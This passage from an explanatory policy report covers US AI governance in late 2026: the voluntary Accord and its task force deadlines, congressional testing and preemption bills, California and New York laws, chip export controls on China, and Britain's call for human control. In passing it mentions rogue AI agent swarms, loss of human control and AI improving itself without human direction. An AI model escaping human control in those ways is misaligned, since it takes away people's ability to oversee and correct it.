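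To carry out the Accord, Trump created a task force called the Super Intelligence Force. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported on 4 October that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, would lead it. The task force started work in mid-October with a 120-day deadline and told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

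The Accord itself set no dates. On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*:

| Deadline | What each company has promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an auditor from outside the company |
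| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check whether it is keeping to the Accord |

All of these commitments remain voluntary. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor's description of the Accord as "nonbinding". The companies have to hire an auditor by New Year's Eve, but the auditor has no deadline to finish. The standards due in January are "internal", so each company can presumably write its own. The promise to hold the board meeting is the weakest, because the White House says only that the companies "will aim" to do so, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

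The promises could still have some legal force because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A company that advertised an audit it never carried out might face action, but one that carried out a superficial audit and described it accurately would probably face little risk.

### The testing bills in Congress

Two weeks before the Accord, Hawley and Blumenthal told congressional leaders that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their letter asked for a vote on their bill to make the Energy Department test advanced AI (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The department, which runs the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, would evaluate the risk of serious incidents, including loss of human control.

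This bill is based on the danger framing, and the senators cited "rogue AI agent swarms" as their reason for urgency. However, they had introduced it before those incidents, so the incidents strengthened their case but did not prompt the bill. The bill had not become law by early December 2026. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends on 3 January, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

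Other bills are meant to satisfy both framings. A bill from Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, would make large developers publish how they handle catastrophic risks. In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators discussed a stronger version of the same trade. Their draft would let the federal government stop companies from releasing unsafe models and would place a "duty of care" on companies, a legal obligation to avoid foreseeable harm. It would also override state AI laws.

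A federal AI law that overrides state laws and sets enforceable safeguards would address both lawmakers' worries about dangerous AI and the concern that varying state rules could put the country behind China. But supporters of existing state laws would have to give them up before knowing how well the federal law works. Cantwell opposes overriding the states if the federal standard is too weak, and some AI safety advocates dislike the Obernolte–Trahan bill for the same reason.

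Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic senator from Minnesota, tried to negotiate a bill of their own. Their talks had stalled by 29 September, when Cruz said that "we don't yet have bipartisan agreement" and that the committee could not take up a bill until after the election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Around the same time, Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, tried to get an AI safety bill through the Senate, but a Republican objection stopped it (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Two of Warner's other bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency, passed.

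### What the states have done

California and New York have gone further than Congress. California's law on frontier models, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also protects whistleblowers and lets the state fine companies that break it. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025, days after Trump issued an order against state AI laws that threatened states with lawsuits and the loss of grants.

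The Accord goes further than California's law in one respect, because it calls for outside audits. But companies that ignore California's law can face a penalty, while those that ignore the Accord risk only embarrassment and the president's anger. Companies that sell to the federal government may worry more about the president's anger than about a penalty.

Hochul's one-year halt to new data centres is also binding, and is due to last into 2027. It responds to the local effects of data centres and does nothing to make AI models safer. A White House official answered it with the race framing. Yet in his own order, Trump had told his advisers to leave most state laws on data centre infrastructure out of their proposal to Congress, which suggests that the administration did not originally see such laws as a serious threat to America's lead.

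### Chips as a test of the race framing

On 8 December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government receiving 25% of the revenue. Three days later, he signed the order about a race for supremacy. If computing power decides that race, a government that wants to win should be reluctant to sell it to its rival. The US government still considers these sales case by case.

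Supporters of the sales also appeal to the race with China. If Chinese companies buy from Nvidia, they depend on American technology, and Huawei loses customers it needs to improve its own chips. The H200 is also a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips. This argument is strongest if China can soon make enough good chips for itself, but Huawei's shortage of memory suggests that China can't. The sales are also hard to reconcile with the Action Plan, which promised exports to allies and tighter controls on adversaries.

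The administration acted more in line with the race framing on 19 November 2026, when a new Commerce Department rule took effect. Chinese AI companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, which gave them computing power without importing the chips. Exporters now need a licence for advanced chips that will go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster (November 2026) explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. This rule is binding, though officials can still grant licences.

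Stopping Chinese companies from renting American AI chips abroad could have a large effect. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say the Chinese developer Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. American companies that sell or rent out the chips will lose business, so the race framing probably influenced the decision. But Chinese companies may still be able to buy H200 chips at home, with Washington's permission.

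### Congress against the White House

Members of both parties want to limit the president's freedom to allow chip sales to China. Mills reports in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (2026) that lawmakers added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the annual defence bill in July 2026. The act would stop American companies from selling Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied the administration to remove or soften it.

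Supporters and opponents of chip controls both said they were protecting America's position. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman from Kansas, argued that Congress should leave the controls out of the defence bill to avoid harming the American chip industry (Tiahrt, 2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, written for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, answered that Washington cannot claim to want to win the race while "aggressively protecting loopholes for China to exploit" (Scissors and Wong, 2026).

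On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three chip bills to the defence bill. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed. Attaching the bills improves their chances because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. By 9 December the chip controls were advancing quickly but were not yet law.

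The race framing led to the chip bills, but a scandal helped advance them. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that lawmakers backed the package after new criticism from both parties over whether Nvidia's leaders had obeyed existing export laws. The bills had been in preparation for months by then. Even if they pass, the administration will still decide on the H200 sales that began the dispute.

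### Trump and Xi

When Trump met Xi in September 2026, during this dispute, Schumer, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts and other Senate Democrats pressed him on chip controls, as Roll Call reported in *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). Warren had also asked Trump to confirm that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would not be at the negotiating table. She evidently feared that Trump would trade chips for something else he wanted from China, which he would be unlikely to do if he thought chips decided the race.

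Talks between Trump and Xi had produced no treaty limiting AI by early December, and Trump had shown little interest in one. In a post on 14 September, he wrote that Xi had just announced that China would do "absolutely nothing to stand in the way of AI", and gave this as a reason for the United States not to regulate it either. If Xi meant this, it was also an opening for talks, since each government could offer to accept limits if the other did.

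The United States and China did agree within the G20, whose 20 members all endorsed nonbinding principles that the United States had promoted. The principles favour light regulation and oppose creating new regulators. The G20's *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), issued in North Carolina on 2 September, has a similar tone and opens with AI's promise to "power a new era of industry". The race framing doesn't easily explain this agreement. If rules slow a country down, an American government trying to beat China should want China to adopt as many as possible. The administration's behaviour makes more sense if it wants light rules everywhere, perhaps because American companies sell AI all over the world.

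### Britain's call for human control

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has gone much further than Trump in adopting the danger framing. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, published by his office on 30 November 2026, he called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants to use the position to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks, beneficial uses, and the disclosure of risks and incidents. But Burnham has not yet made binding rules at home. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that he wants international principles to come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee had requested in September. He has therefore put off legislation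 while taking the danger seriously, and without using China as the reason. He will also need the agreement of governments that have just endorsed light regulation, including Trump's and Xi's.
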